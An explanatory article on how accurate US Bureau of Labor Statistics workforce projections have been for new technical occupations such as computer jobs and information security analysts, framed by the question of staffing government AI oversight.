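# How accurate government workforce forecasts for new technical occupations have been, and what that means for staffing AI oversight

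## What an official workforce forecast measures and how it is made

Governments forecast how many people will work in each occupation some years ahead, and colleges, training agencies and budget offices use these forecasts to plan. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), a statistical agency in the Department of Labor, publishes new ten-year projections every year. They cover about 800 occupations and 300 industries, according to its *Employment Projections Data Overview*. The latest set, published in August 2026, covers 2025 to 2035.

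Cybersecurity and data science have a shorter statistical history to extrapolate from than an occupation such as nursing, and their official categories changed during it. Governments that want to test AI models and enforce rules on them will hire from these occupations, and from some that have no official category yet, so the accuracy of earlier forecasts for new technical work matters to them. Checking a forecast against the outcome requires knowing what it claimed, which is hard to learn from press reports because they use "forecast" for several kinds of figure.

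### Four kinds of figure

| Figure | What it claims | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Employment in an occupation will reach a certain level if stated assumptions hold | The assumptions hold and employment in the target year is at another level |
| Shortage estimate | Employers want, or will want, more workers than will take the job at the going wage | Pay rises no faster than elsewhere and employers fill posts without unusual effort |
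| Vacancy count | Employers have a certain number of unfilled posts on a given day | A recount finds that some posts did not exist, or that nobody was recruiting for them |
| Headcount target | An organisation will employ a certain number of people by a given date | The payroll on that date |

In the technical note to the 2025–2035 edition of *Employment Projections*, BLS describes its figures as what would happen under specific assumptions, not as a forecast. This makes them harder to refute than they look. If a recession cuts employment in the target year, BLS can fairly reply that it had assumed full employment, but a college that opened a course because of the projection is still affected. It therefore makes sense to check both the projected level and something that a recession disturbs less, such as the occupation's share of all jobs. Stekler and Thomas (2005) argue in *Evaluating BLS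 labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* for giving more weight to the second kind of check, since events peculiar to one target year can overwhelm the first.

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a sustained gap between the number of workers employers want and the number available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions. If employers would hire 1,000 analysts at the going salary and 800 people would take the job, the shortage is 200. Higher pay should close the gap by attracting workers and reducing the number employers want. This can be slow because training takes years, employers take time to notice that they are offering too little, and some cannot offer more. *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (Veneri, 1999) gives the example of school systems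 that must pay mathematics teachers on the same scale as everyone else while private firms compete for the same graduates.

An older definition, which Veneri traces to the economists David Blank and George Stigler in 1957, treats a shortage as a shortfall from a social goal, such as having enough teachers to keep classes at a certain size. Wage data cannot disprove a shortage defined this way. The claim that a country needs 500 more AI inspectors usually relies on this definition, so the argument is about the goal.

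Veneri proposed three conditions for identifying the market kind of shortage: employment in the occupation grows at least 50 percent faster than average, wages rise at least 30 percent faster, and unemployment is at least 30 percent below average. She admitted that the thresholds were somewhat arbitrary. Seven of 68 occupations met all three conditions in the tight labour market of 1992–97. Independent reports of a shortage existed for only one of the seven, special education teachers, so the test seems to pick up a good deal besides shortages. Barnow and colleagues chose not to use a numerical test and instead looked at whether employers were using more overtime, recruiting more widely and lowering entry requirements.

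A shortage estimate for a future year has a further weakness. It is the difference between two forecasts, so a small error in either one can produce a large error in the estimate. Suppose an analyst expects employers to want 100,000 workers and 90,000 to be available. If demand turns out 5 percent lower, the shortage falls by half, from 10,000 to 5,000.

Vacancy counts describe the present. In its monthly survey of job openings, BLS counts a job only if there is work to do, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting outside the establishment. Even an accurate count does not establish a shortage, because a balanced market would still have some vacancies while employers replaced people who had left, and there is no agreed figure for how many are too many.

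Headcount targets are partly decisions. If an agency plans to have 200 staff by a certain March and has 140, payroll records show that it missed the target, but not whether it lacked candidates or the finance ministry withdrew the money.

### From population to occupation

BLS has used roughly the same method since the late 1970s. *Employment Projections*, a chapter of the agency's methods handbook, describes it most fully. The method has six steps, which BLS repeats several times until the results agree with one another.

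A BLS forecast begins with the labour force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one. BLS splits the Census Bureau's population projection by age, sex, race and ethnicity, then multiplies the size of each group by the share it expects to be in the labour force. It extrapolates these shares, called participation rates, from past trends.

BLS then enters the projected labour force into a commercial model of the whole economy, which projects gross domestic product (GDP) for the target year. The model assumes full employment in that year, meaning that some people are between jobs but nobody is out of work because demand is weak. In the third step, BLS divides GDP among the goods and services that households, firms, governments and foreign customers buy. In the handbook's example, a $20 sweater is split into $10 of textiles and $10 of retailing because the two amounts support different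 jobs.

GDP counts final sales only, so it includes the car and leaves out the steel that went into it as a separate item. To find how much each industry must produce, BLS uses an input-output model, which records what industries buy from one another:

*g* = *D*(*I* − *BD*)⁻¹*e*

Here *e* is the final demand for each commodity, *B* holds the amount of each commodity that each industry uses per dollar of its output, *D* holds each industry's share in making each commodity, *I* is the identity matrix, and *g* is the output of each industry. The inverted matrix accounts for the whole chain of purchases behind final demand, such as the steel used to make a car and the energy used to make that steel.

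In the fifth step, BLS estimates how many jobs each industry's output will require. It first uses past data to estimate how the industry's total hours of work vary with output, wages relative to prices, and a time trend that stands in for technology. It then converts the hours into jobs using average weekly hours, and its analysts check whether the implied productivity looks plausible.

Only in the last step do occupations appear. Each industry has a staffing pattern, the share of each occupation in its employment, which BLS observes in a large survey of employers called Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS). Employment in an occupation is then the sum, over all industries, of the industry's employment times the occupation's share of it:

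*E*ₒ = Σᵢ *N*ᵢ × *s*ₒᵢ

where *E*ₒ is employment in occupation *o*, *N*ᵢ is employment in industry *i*, and *s*ₒᵢ is the occupation's share in that industry. Take an invented economy in which two industries, software and hospitals, employ security analysts.

| Industry | Jobs now | Analysts' share | Analysts now | Jobs in ten years | Analysts' share | Analysts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
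| Software | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 120,000 | 6% | 7,200 |
| Hospitals | 400,000 | 0.5% | 2,000 | 440,000 | 0.75% | 3,300 |
| Both | 500,000 | | 7,000 | 560,000 | | 10,500 |

BLS projects growth of 50 percent. If the shares had been left unchanged, the projection would be 17 percent, or 8,200 analysts. About two thirds of the growth therefore depends on two small percentages in the sixth column, which come largely from judgement. BLS economists read articles, interview experts and study historical data, then decide whether an occupation's share of an industry will rise or fall, and by how much. They look for changes in what the industry produces, who employs the people doing a task, how productive those people are, and whether another occupation or a machine takes over the task. Because the shares within an industry must add up to 100 percent, raising one means lowering others. For an old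 occupation with steady shares, most of the projected change comes from the industries, for which BLS has long data series and fitted equations. The projection for a new occupation relies much less on those data and equations.

BLS also publishes projected "openings", which are easy to confuse with vacancies. Openings are the new jobs plus the jobs of people BLS expects to retire, leave the labour force or move to other occupations. In most occupations the replacements far outnumber the new jobs, so an occupation can have many openings while it shrinks.

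### Why the projections contain no shortage

BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agency does not project labour shortages or surpluses. This follows from the first two steps, in which BLS projects the labour force and then assumes, in its model of the economy, that everyone in it will be employed in the target year except people between jobs. A larger projected labour force therefore raises projected employment, and no gap can open between labour supply and demand.

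People have tried to estimate labour shortages by subtracting the projected labour force from projected employment. BLS rejects this method because the labour force is a count of people, while employment is a count of jobs. A nurse who works at two hospitals counts once in the labour force and twice in employment.

The same assumption applies to the figure for a single occupation, which is the number of jobs the economy would support if it were in balance. BLS does not project how many people will have trained for those jobs. Anyone who compares projected openings with the number of graduates and concludes that there will be a shortage is making a new estimate, which relies on a supply forecast that BLS never issued.

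### How a new job gets a code

All these calculations require first deciding which jobs belong to the occupation. American agencies use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which the White House Office of Management and Budget sets. The current version dates from 2018 and has 867 detailed occupations, each with a six-digit code.

A new kind of job starts without its own occupational code. Survey staff assign it to an existing occupation with matching work or, if there is none, to a residual category with "All Other" in its title. It can get its own code only through a revision of the whole classification. BLS's *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* explains that a committee of federal agencies considers whether the work differs enough from that of existing occupations, and whether BLS or the Census Bureau can collect and publish data on it. There is no minimum number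 of workers, but a few thousand people concentrated in one industry are easier for a survey to pick up than the same number spread across the economy. The committee disregards the perceived importance of the workers and the number of people who write in to support a proposal.

Revisions to the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) are rare and slow. The 2018 revision took more than five years. Planning for the next one began in late 2023, and the first call for public comment went out in June 2024. BLS's *2028 SOC Revision* tentatively schedules the final list for 2027 and its first use by agencies for 2028. After that, the budget office intends to consider revisions every ten years, so an occupation that becomes distinct too late for the 2028 list may not be added until 2038.

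A change in the occupational codes takes three years to work through the OEWS survey, because each estimate pools six half-yearly rounds of questionnaires. The May 2015 estimate, for example, drew on answers going back to November 2012. Pooling gives a sample of more than a million establishments, large enough to produce estimates for small occupations. BLS had to publish hybrid categories in 2010 and 2011 because the pooled answers mixed old and new codes. If the delay is the same after 2028, the first estimates based wholly on the new codes will be those for about 2030, and nobody will be able to check a ten-year projection from that base until 2040.

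Pooling also obscures recent growth. Suppose an occupation's share of an industry doubles each year, from 1 percent to 2 and then 4. The three-year average is 2.3 percent, little more than half the current share. BLS used to adjust the pooled data for growth in each industry's total employment, but that didn't correct for changes in an occupation's share of the industry. Since the May 2021 estimates, BLS has used a model-based method, still with six panels over three years, according to its memo *Implementing New Estimation Methodology for the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*. In *OEWS Wages*, California's Employment Development Department discourages any use of the survey to track change over time.

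A revision can also move people who have not changed jobs into a different occupation, which appears in the statistics as growth in one occupation and decline in another. Wyatt (2010), in *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, reports that the employer survey counted 8.3 million managers in 1998 and 5.9 million in 2006. Wyatt thinks a stricter definition of "manager" is a likelier cause of the fall than companies cutting management jobs. A projection made under the old definition then looks far too high.

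Evaluators have often dropped occupations that they could not match between the old and new codes. Wyatt could use only about half of those that BLS had projected in 1996. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* records a smaller loss for the decade to 2016, 81 of 840 occupations. For the decade to 2024, BLS instead mapped every occupation from the old codes to the new, merging some and splitting others in fixed ratios. An evaluation that keeps only unchanged codes is likely to lose technical jobs in particular, because computer occupations were among the areas that the 2018 revision changed most.

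### How to score a projection

A projection's percentage error is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, and no other organisation makes comparable projections independently of BLS. Stekler and Thomas therefore recommended comparing BLS's projections with those of a naïve model, a rule so simple that any serious method should beat it. One such model extends each occupation's past growth. The one BLS now uses for occupations, described in its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, assumes that every occupation keeps its present share of all jobs.

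In an invented economy with three occupations, a forecaster expects total employment to grow from 1,000 to 1,100, but it does not grow. Percentages are shares of all jobs.

| Occupation | Base year | Projected | Naïve model | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 100 (10%) | 154 (14%) | 110 (10%) | 160 (16%) |
| Clerks | 400 (40%) | 385 (35%) | 440 (40%) | 350 (35%) |
| Nurses | 500 (50%) | 561 (51%) | 550 (50%) | 490 (49%) |
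| All jobs | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

*Direction of change* is the percentage of occupations for which the forecaster correctly projected growth or decline. The projection is right about analysts and clerks and wrong about nurses, so it scores 67 percent. The naïve model projects growth for every occupation and scores 33 percent. That rule is hard to beat in a decade when most occupations grow, and it scored higher than BLS on this measure for 1996–2006. Yet BLS advises readers to rely on the direction of a projected change and its size relative to other occupations, rather than on the precise number.

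*Absolute percent error* is the gap between projected and actual employment, divided by actual employment. For analysts it is 6 divided by 160, or about 4 percent, compared with 31 percent for the naïve model. Evaluators average the errors over all occupations, either counting each occupation equally (9 percent here) or weighting each by its size (11 percent). Dividing by actual employment makes the error much larger for predicting a boom that doesn't happen than for missing one that does, which matters for new occupations. Projecting 1,000 jobs when 10,000 appear gives an error of 90 percent, while projecting 10,000 when 1,000 appear gives an error of 900 percent.

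The *sum of differences in employment shares* measures only errors in how jobs are distributed among occupations. The forecaster's share was 2 percentage points too low for analysts, 2 points too high for nurses, and exactly right for clerks, for a sum of 4. The naïve model's sum is 6 + 5 + 1, or 12. The projected number of clerks was 10 percent too high, but this adds nothing to the forecaster's sum because the error came entirely from expecting more jobs overall. Older evaluations use a dissimilarity index, which in Stekler and Thomas's formula is half the sum. In the example it is 2, meaning that 2 percent of the projected jobs would have to move from nurses to analysts to match the actual distribution. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 gives the full sum, so its figures are twice what that formula would give for the same data.

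Small occupations have little effect on this measure. If an occupation ends the decade with 0.1 percent of all jobs and the forecast was 0.05 percent, the absolute percent error is about 50 percent, but the miss adds only 0.05 percentage points to the sum. A set of projections can therefore beat the naïve model by a wide margin even if its figures for cybersecurity or data science are badly wrong.

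## What forecasters found when they checked their own projections

BLS has published evaluations of its occupational projections since at least 1980, when it compared its projections for 1975 with what happened. Rosenthal (1999), then head of the agency's projections office, reviewed its record in *The quality of BLS projections*. He found that BLS had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. People planning a technical workforce need projections for particular occupations, many of them small and recently defined, and BLS has been less accurate on those. All of this evidence is American and tests only one agency's method.

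### Errors in the projections for 2000

The most detailed evaluation covers the projections for 2000 that BLS published in 1989. Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, compared projected and actual employment in 338 of nearly 500 occupations. They left out residual categories, occupations whose definitions had changed, and occupations with 25,000 workers or fewer in 1988. A new classification came into use in 2000, so they had to estimate that year's employment under the old codes. They did this by applying each industry's 1998 staffing patterns to its employment in 2000.

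The mean absolute percent error was 23.2 percent, and it was larger for small occupations.

| Workers in 1988 | Mean absolute percent error |
|---|---|
| At least 600,000 | 14.8 |
| 300,000 to 599,999 | 20.0 |
| 100,000 to 299,999 | 20.1 |
| 50,000 to 99,999 | 23.6 |
| 25,000 to 49,999 | 32.7 |

Alpert and Auyer excluded the smallest occupations, for which errors were probably even larger. Surveys reach few workers in these occupations, so the starting figure is uncertain, and a change in one industry can greatly affect total employment.

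Stekler and Thomas examined the same 338 occupations and calculated a mean error of 45.2 percent, almost twice Alpert and Auyer's figure. The distribution of errors that Alpert and Auyer published supports their lower figure. In it, 116 occupations have errors below 10 percent and only 22 have errors of 60 percent or more, which implies a mean of about 24 percent. The papers also disagree about the mean weighted by employment, which is 4.4 percent in Alpert and Auyer and 15 percent in Stekler and Thomas. Here the same distribution fits the higher figure. BLS therefore seems to have missed by an average of about 23 percent when every occupation counts equally, and about 15 percent when occupations are weighted by employment.

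BLS got the direction of change right for roughly 70 percent of the occupations. Because 232 of the 338 grew, predicting growth for all of them would have been right 69 percent of the time. BLS had trouble foreseeing declines, projecting them for only 32 of the 106 occupations that shrank.

BLS also missed most of the occupations that grew fast. In its careers handbook, it described an occupation as growing "much faster than average" if it expected an increase of 31 percent or more. It gave 38 of the 338 occupations this label, and 25 of them did grow that fast. But 106 occupations grew that fast in all, so BLS had identified fewer than one in four. The label was usually right, but a planner who assumed that every occupation without it would grow slowly would often have been wrong.

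The mean error barely reflects these missed booms, because dividing by actual employment keeps their percentage errors low. BLS had projected too many jobs for all 22 occupations with errors of 60 percent or more, which included typesetters, typists and service station attendants. The largest error for missed growth was 54 percent, for precision assemblers of electrical equipment.

### Computer jobs in the 1990s

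The projections for the two largest computer occupations, programmers and systems analysts, look very good. To find out why each projection was right or wrong, Alpert and Auyer reran the last step of the calculation twice. In one run they multiplied BLS's projected staffing patterns by each industry's actual employment, so any remaining error came from the staffing patterns. In the other they used the actual staffing patterns with BLS's projected industry employment, so any error came from the industry projections. The table gives employment in thousands and errors in percent.

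| Occupation | 1988 | Projected 2000 | Actual 2000 | Total error | Staffing-pattern error | Industry error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 519 | 769 | 731 | 5.1 | 27.5 | 22.8 |
| Systems analysts | 403 | 617 | 653 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Data entry keyers | 452 | 426 | 471 | 9.4 | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| Data-processing equipment repairers | 71 | 115 | 81 | 41.0 | 54.7 | 19.2 |
| Computer operators | 275 | 354 | 241 | 46.7 | 74.8 | 10.4 |
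| Electrical and electronics engineers | 439 | 615 | 369 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 4.7 |

BLS projected 769,000 programmers, and there were 731,000. This small error combined two large ones. Alpert and Auyer give the size of each but not its direction. The two must have partly offset each other, because otherwise the projection would have been off by more than 40 percent. Most likely, BLS underestimated growth in the industries that employ programmers and overestimated programmers' share of jobs in those industries. Stekler and Thomas's ranking of industries fits this explanation, since computer and data processing services grew the fastest of 174 industries and BLS had expected it to rank ninth.

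If that is right, correct industry figures would have raised the projection to about 932,000 programmers, and correct staffing patterns would have lowered it to about 564,000. An analyst who had foreseen the computer boom but changed nothing else would have made the error for programmers five times larger. The close result for 2000 is therefore weak evidence that the method works for computer jobs.

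The projection for systems analysts was also close, but it covered only some computer specialists. In 1988 systems analysts were the only computer specialists apart from programmers for whom BLS made a projection. Between 1989 and 1998 the employer survey gained three more categories, including a residual one for other computer scientists, and by 2000 these three held about a million workers. A planner who used the projected 617,000 systems analysts as the total for computer specialists other than programmers would have planned for little more than a third of the actual number.

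Alpert and Auyer attribute the missing million workers to changes in the classification, and regard the projection for systems analysts as accurate. Those changes explain why the workers had no category in 1988, but not where they all came from. Some had already been counted under other titles. Computer engineers, for example, counted as electrical and electronics engineers until 1989, when they got their own code in the survey. This is one reason the number of electrical engineers fell by 16 percent when BLS had projected growth of 40 percent. In the simulation, nearly all of that error comes from staffing patterns, because moving workers to another code lowers an occupation's share of its industry just as replacing them would.

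BLS projected 246,000 too many electrical engineers. Even if all of those missing engineers had moved to the new computer code, they would account for only a quarter of the million workers in it. Others may have moved from programming, which would help explain the staffing-pattern error for programmers. But a good part of the million was probably new employment in kinds of work for which BLS had no category when it made the projection. The mean error of 23.2 percent excludes the new code because BLS had made no projection for it.

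BLS also expected jobs repairing and operating computers to grow as computer use grew, but growth in use was a poor guide to how many people would be needed to keep the machines running. It projected 61 percent more repairers of data-processing equipment, but the number rose by only 14 percent because newer machines broke down less often and could diagnose many of their own faults. The number of computer operators fell by 12 percent, although BLS had projected a 29 percent increase.

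### Why BLS was too cautious

The mean error across all 338 occupations was 23.2 percent. Perfect knowledge of industry employment would have reduced it only to 22.6 percent, while perfect knowledge of staffing patterns would have reduced it to 9.3 percent. Staffing patterns were the main source of error for 54 percent of occupations and industry employment for 21 percent, and the two mattered equally for the rest. Most of the error came from staffing patterns, the part of the projection that relies most on analysts' judgement.

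Aerospace engineering was one exception. BLS projected 88,000 aerospace engineers, but there were only 52,000, mainly because aerospace manufacturing shrank by 3.9 percent a year and BLS had expected slight growth. Forecasts for any occupation that depends on one industry, or on one government's spending, can be wrong in this way even when analysts understand the work well.

Analysts usually erred in the staffing patterns by expecting shares to change less than they did, so the projections clustered around average growth. BLS placed about 30 percent of occupations in the average-growth range, but only 15 percent of occupations ended up in it. Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, had also found the projections for 1995 too conservative, although BLS had foreseen most of the general trends.

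BLS guidelines encouraged small adjustments. For the 2000 projections, analysts treated a change of 5 to 9 percent in an occupation's share of an industry as small, 10 to 19 percent as moderate, and 20 percent or more as significant, so a share that doubled was in the same category as one that rose by 20 percent. In the early 1990s, BLS extended the scale so that "large" meant 20 to 35 percent and "very large" meant 50 percent or more.

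BLS overestimated the effect of automation on some jobs and underestimated it on others. It expected bar-code readers to hold down the number of cashiers and machinery to replace hand packers, but employment grew by 42 percent for cashiers and 60 percent for hand packers. It underestimated office automation, projecting 385,000 more general secretaries when the number actually fell by 59,000. It also projected that travel agents would be among the fastest-growing occupations because people would travel more. People did travel more, but many of them booked online, which BLS had not anticipated in 1988.

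### Too much growth after 1996

BLS made its next thoroughly evaluated set of projections, for 1996–2006, in the middle of the computer boom, and this time it overestimated the industry's growth. Wyatt reports that BLS projected employment in computer and data processing services would rise from 1.21 million to 2.51 million, but it reached only 1.98 million. BLS had overstated 2006 employment by 27 percent and the number of new jobs by 69 percent. It correctly projected that the industry would be one of the fastest-growing in the economy, and the industry ranked third. A college could have relied on the projection to choose computing as a field to expand, but not to decide how much to expand it.

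The evaluation doesn't show what happened to most computer occupations in that decade, because Wyatt could match only half of all occupations to the new codes, and programmers, systems analysts and computer engineers were not among them. The closest occupations it does cover are listed below.

| Occupation | 1996 | Projected 2006 | Actual 2006 | Absolute percent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer operators | 291,000 | 198,000 | 130,000 | 52 |
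| Data entry keyers | 436,000 | 462,000 | 313,000 | 48 |
| Desktop publishers | 30,000 | 53,000 | 32,000 | 66 |
| Statisticians | 14,000 | 14,000 | 22,000 | 38 |

Desktop publishing was a young technical occupation in 1996. BLS projected that it would grow by 74 percent, but it grew by 5 percent. For statisticians, an old occupation, BLS projected growth of less than 1 percent, but their number rose by 62 percent. The second comparison deserves some caution, because Wyatt warns that occupation codes were matched imperfectly and that some occupations jumped or fell in the single year when the new classification came in. Each occupation had fewer than 60,000 workers, but either projection would still have misled anyone planning courses.

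The mean error over all the occupations Wyatt could compare was 31.4 percent, or 17.6 percent weighted by employment. This does not mean BLS had become less accurate since the previous evaluation, because Wyatt included occupations with only a few thousand workers, which Alpert and Auyer had left out. Wyatt also included managers, whose mean error was 67 percent, largely because the new codes defined them more narrowly. Other errors came from events in the wider economy. For example, BLS did not foresee the housing bubble, so it projected too few construction managers, architects and civil engineers.

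### The decade to 2024

BLS has used a standard format for projections made from 2012 onwards. *Projections Evaluations* describes the format as designed to be comparable over time. The agency did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections, because the pandemic had distorted employment in 2020. For 2012–22, it compared only occupations whose old code matched a single new one, according to BLS's account of its methods. This excluded occupations that had gained their own code during the decade, along with the occupations they had previously been part of. The test therefore omits many new kinds of work, because an occupation is new in the statistics when it has recently received its own code.

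To evaluate its 2014–24 projections, BLS converted old occupation codes to new ones. This brings the new occupations back into the evaluation, but sometimes assigns them projections that nobody made. Suppose an old code covers 100,000 people, 20,000 of whom do work that later gets its own code, and BLS projects 110,000 for the old code. Splitting that projection in proportion gives the new occupation 22,000. If it has 60,000 workers by the target year, BLS records a miss of 38,000 for an occupation it never projected separately. If BLS merges codes instead, the larger total can hide fast growth in a new occupation.

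The results, which BLS published in April 2026, show that it correctly projected the direction of change for 19 of 22 occupational groups, or 86 percent. These are broad groups, such as legal occupations, while the 70 percent for 1988–2000 covered hundreds of separate occupations, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Four of the 22 groups declined, so predicting growth for every group would have scored 82 percent.

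Average growth across occupations was 12.9 percent, about twice the 6.5 percent that BLS had projected. BLS attributes the difference to the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic. The error is smaller when measured by the level of employment, since the economy in 2024 had about 6 percent more jobs than BLS had expected. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* confirms this for nonfarm payroll employment, which was 158.6 million jobs against a projected 149.1 million.

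Comparing shares of employment removes most of this error in the total. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, BLS's projected share was off by 0.45 percentage points, while a naïve model that kept every occupation's share constant was off by 0.62. BLS does not report whether these shares were too high or too low. Most likely, the group's share of all jobs rose by 0.62 points and BLS projected 0.17 of this, a little over a quarter. The remaining 0.45 points amount to about 700,000 jobs. If so, BLS correctly expected computer jobs to grow faster than other jobs but underestimated the difference, as it had in 1988.

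Two of the industry results concern technical and public employment. BLS projected that employment in the information sector, which includes software publishing, would fall, but it grew and ended 8 percent above the projection. BLS also projected that the federal government would shrink to 2.35 million employees by 2024, but the actual figure was 3.0 million. The projection was off by 22 percent, while extending the trend of the previous ten years would have given an error of 3 percent. Federal employment depends on budgets that Congress has not yet passed when BLS makes its projection, and an economic model has no particular advantage in predicting them.

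In most other sectors, BLS projections were much more accurate than the trend lines, but the trend lines were a weak benchmark. They were based on the years before 2014, which included the Great Recession, and implied that construction would employ 3.5 million people in 2024. BLS projected 6.9 million, and the actual figure was 8.2 million.

### Would a simpler rule have done as well?

Outside economists began asking this before BLS did. In *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, Bishop and Carter (1991) compared BLS's 1981 projections for 1990 with actual employment in 1989. BLS had expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to make up 28 percent of employment growth, but they made up 52 percent. Factory operatives, labourers, farm labourers and service workers made up 9 percent, compared with a projected 34 percent. Analysts at the time were using the projections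 to argue that technology would mostly create low-skilled jobs.

The size of the error depends partly on which survey is used. Bishop and Carter relied mainly on a survey of households, and the shortfall for professional and technical jobs disappears if one uses the survey of employers instead. Both surveys show that BLS projected too many low-skilled jobs and too few managers, whose numbers rose by 57 percent when BLS had projected 20 percent.

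Bishop and Carter then tried a simple alternative. They measured how fast each of 12 broad groups had gained or lost share between 1972 and 1980, and assumed that the same rate would continue until 1989. The mean error was 6.5 percent, about half that of BLS. BLS had mostly assumed that shares would stay stable. Bishop and Carter concluded that analysts should instead assume stable trends in staffing unless they have evidence to the contrary.

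This comparison favours the trend, because it starts from 1980, while BLS started from 1978 and had to project two years further ahead. A fairer test is how much each method reduces the error from assuming that all occupations grow at the same rate. BLS reduced it by 37 percent and the simple trend by 52 percent. Bishop and Carter also fitted a trend that allowed for unemployment, which was high in 1980 and had temporarily raised the professional share of jobs. They considered this version sounder in principle, but it reduced the error by only 38 percent, barely more than BLS, so some of the simple trend's success was luck.

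The projections BLS made around 1970, when it did extrapolate trends in staffing patterns from the 1950 and 1960 censuses, better support their argument. Compared with assuming equal growth, those projections cut the error by 59 percent for 1966–75 and 45 percent for 1970–80. BLS made them in advance, so nobody could have chosen the method to fit the outcome.

In an editor's note printed with the article, BLS welcomed the criticism and warned that a 1983 change in classification would make the 1990 projections extremely difficult to evaluate. Its own evaluation the following year, *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment*, largely supported the criticism. BLS had projected average growth for too many occupations and too little growth for most of those it expected to grow rapidly.

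In a later test, Stekler and Thomas, whom BLS commissioned to review its methods, found that its projections were better than trends for broad occupational groups and about as good for industries. They used the dissimilarity index, on which lower is better, to measure how well BLS had projected the distribution of jobs among nine major occupational groups in 2000. BLS scored 2.1, compared with 3.1 for assuming constant shares and 4.5 for extending the trends of 1976–88. BLS and the trend ranked the growth of 174 industries equally well, but the trend did better for computer services, ranking the industry second where BLS had put it ninth. Stekler and Thomas could not calculate a trend for detailed occupations because too many definitions had changed.

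BLS said it would add their tests to its own, and Wyatt compared the 1996–2006 projections with several naïve models. Extrapolating each occupation's growth between two past years gave worse results than assuming its share of employment stayed constant. A trend fitted through all the years from 1986 to 1996 did slightly better than constant shares but slightly worse than the BLS projections.

Evaluators have applied only one rule, assuming constant shares, to detailed occupations in all three periods. Lower scores in the table are better. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the evaluators covered different occupations and used different scales.

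| Period | BLS | Constant shares | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | 7.64 | 8.43 | 9% |
| 1996–2006 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 6% |
| 2014–24 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 7% |

BLS has been more accurate each time than the rule, which assumes that the mix of occupations never changes, by a small and fairly steady margin. For 2014–24, BLS came closer than the rule for 475 detailed occupations and was further off for 345. The interviews, reading and modelling behind the projections remove less than a tenth of the rule's error. The margin could be wider or narrower for new technical occupations, which these totals do not show separately.

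Neither trends nor constant shares help much in projecting an occupation that has only just received a code. It has no past growth to extrapolate, and assuming a constant share rules out the rapid growth that planners want to know about. In the early 1980s, the BLS handbook told analysts to develop no trend for an occupation that had been added to the survey or redefined since the last round, and to hold its share of each industry constant in the first draft of the projection. Any growth in that share then depended on an analyst who knew the work well enough to overrule the draft. Bishop and Carter report that the small staff regarded projecting a big change as "going out on a limb".

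## Projections and outcomes for information security analysts and data scientists

Two new technical occupations have had their own codes long enough that several editions of the projections can be checked against later counts. Information security analysts, who protect an organisation's networks and data, got a code in the 2010 classification. Data scientists, who build statistical models from large collections of data, got one in the 2018 classification. BLS projected fast growth for both, and both grew much faster than that. For data scientists, though, a good part of the recorded growth probably came from reclassification.

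### Information security analysts

BLS could not project security analysts separately at first, because its survey pool still mixed old and new occupation codes. In the 2010–20 edition, it combined them with two other occupations. *Information Security Analysts, Web Developers, and Computer Network Architects*, an entry in the agency's careers handbook, gives the group 302,300 jobs in 2010 and a projected 367,900 in 2020. The 2019 figures in *Why computer occupations are behind strong STEM employment growth* (Zilberman and Ice, 2021) add up to about 465,000 jobs for the same three occupations. That total overstates how far the projection fell short, because it includes digital interface designers, whom BLS by then counted with web developers.

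Security analysts have had their own projection since 2012. The table's last column shows how fast their employment actually grew between each base year and 2025, when it reached 192,900 according to BLS's *Information Security Analysts*.

| Edition | Jobs in base year | Projected jobs | Projected growth | Projected growth per year | Actual growth per year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–22 | 75,100 | 102,500 | 36.5% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
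| 2014–24 | 75,100 to 100,000 | 89,000 to 118,000 | 18% | 1.7% | 6% to 9% |
| 2016–26 | 100,000 | 128,500 | 28.5% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| 2019–29 | 131,000 | 171,900 | 31.2% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| 2024–34 | 182,800 | 234,900 | 28.5% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| 2025–35 | 192,900 | 233,400 | 21.0% | 1.9% | |

Growth has been more than twice the projected rate in every edition old enough to check, although the 2024–34 comparison covers only one year. In *Occupational employment projections to 2022* (2013), BLS expected employment of security analysts to grow faster than any other computer or mathematical occupation and to increase by 27,400 jobs in ten years. It increased by 24,900 in the first four, based on the 2016 figure of 100,000 jobs that BLS gives in *Interview with a ... Cybersecurity consultant* (2018). If employment grew at an even rate between 2019 and 2024, it was about 160,000 in 2022, and the projection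 of 102,500 was 36 percent too low.

BLS halved the projected growth rate in its next edition, just before employment roughly doubled. McCarthy, in *Cyberattacks driving demand for information security pros in healthcare, BLS says*, reported the new rate, 18 percent, as a sign of great demand. The table gives a range for 2014 on the assumption that employment that year lay between the 2012 and 2016 levels. Growth of 18 percent from anywhere in that range gives at most 118,000 jobs in 2024. The actual number was 182,800, so the projection was at least 35 percent too low.

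Lower expectations for the whole economy explain only a small part of the cut. BLS projected 6.5 percent more jobs overall for 2014–24, compared with 10.8 percent in the previous edition. It also cut the implied rise in the occupation's share of all jobs from 23 percent to 11 percent. The unexpectedly strong economy after 2014 doesn't explain much of the error either. If BLS had known the total number of jobs in 2024 and kept the same forecast for the occupation's share, it would have projected 25 percent growth in the occupation. Actual growth was between 83 and 143 percent.

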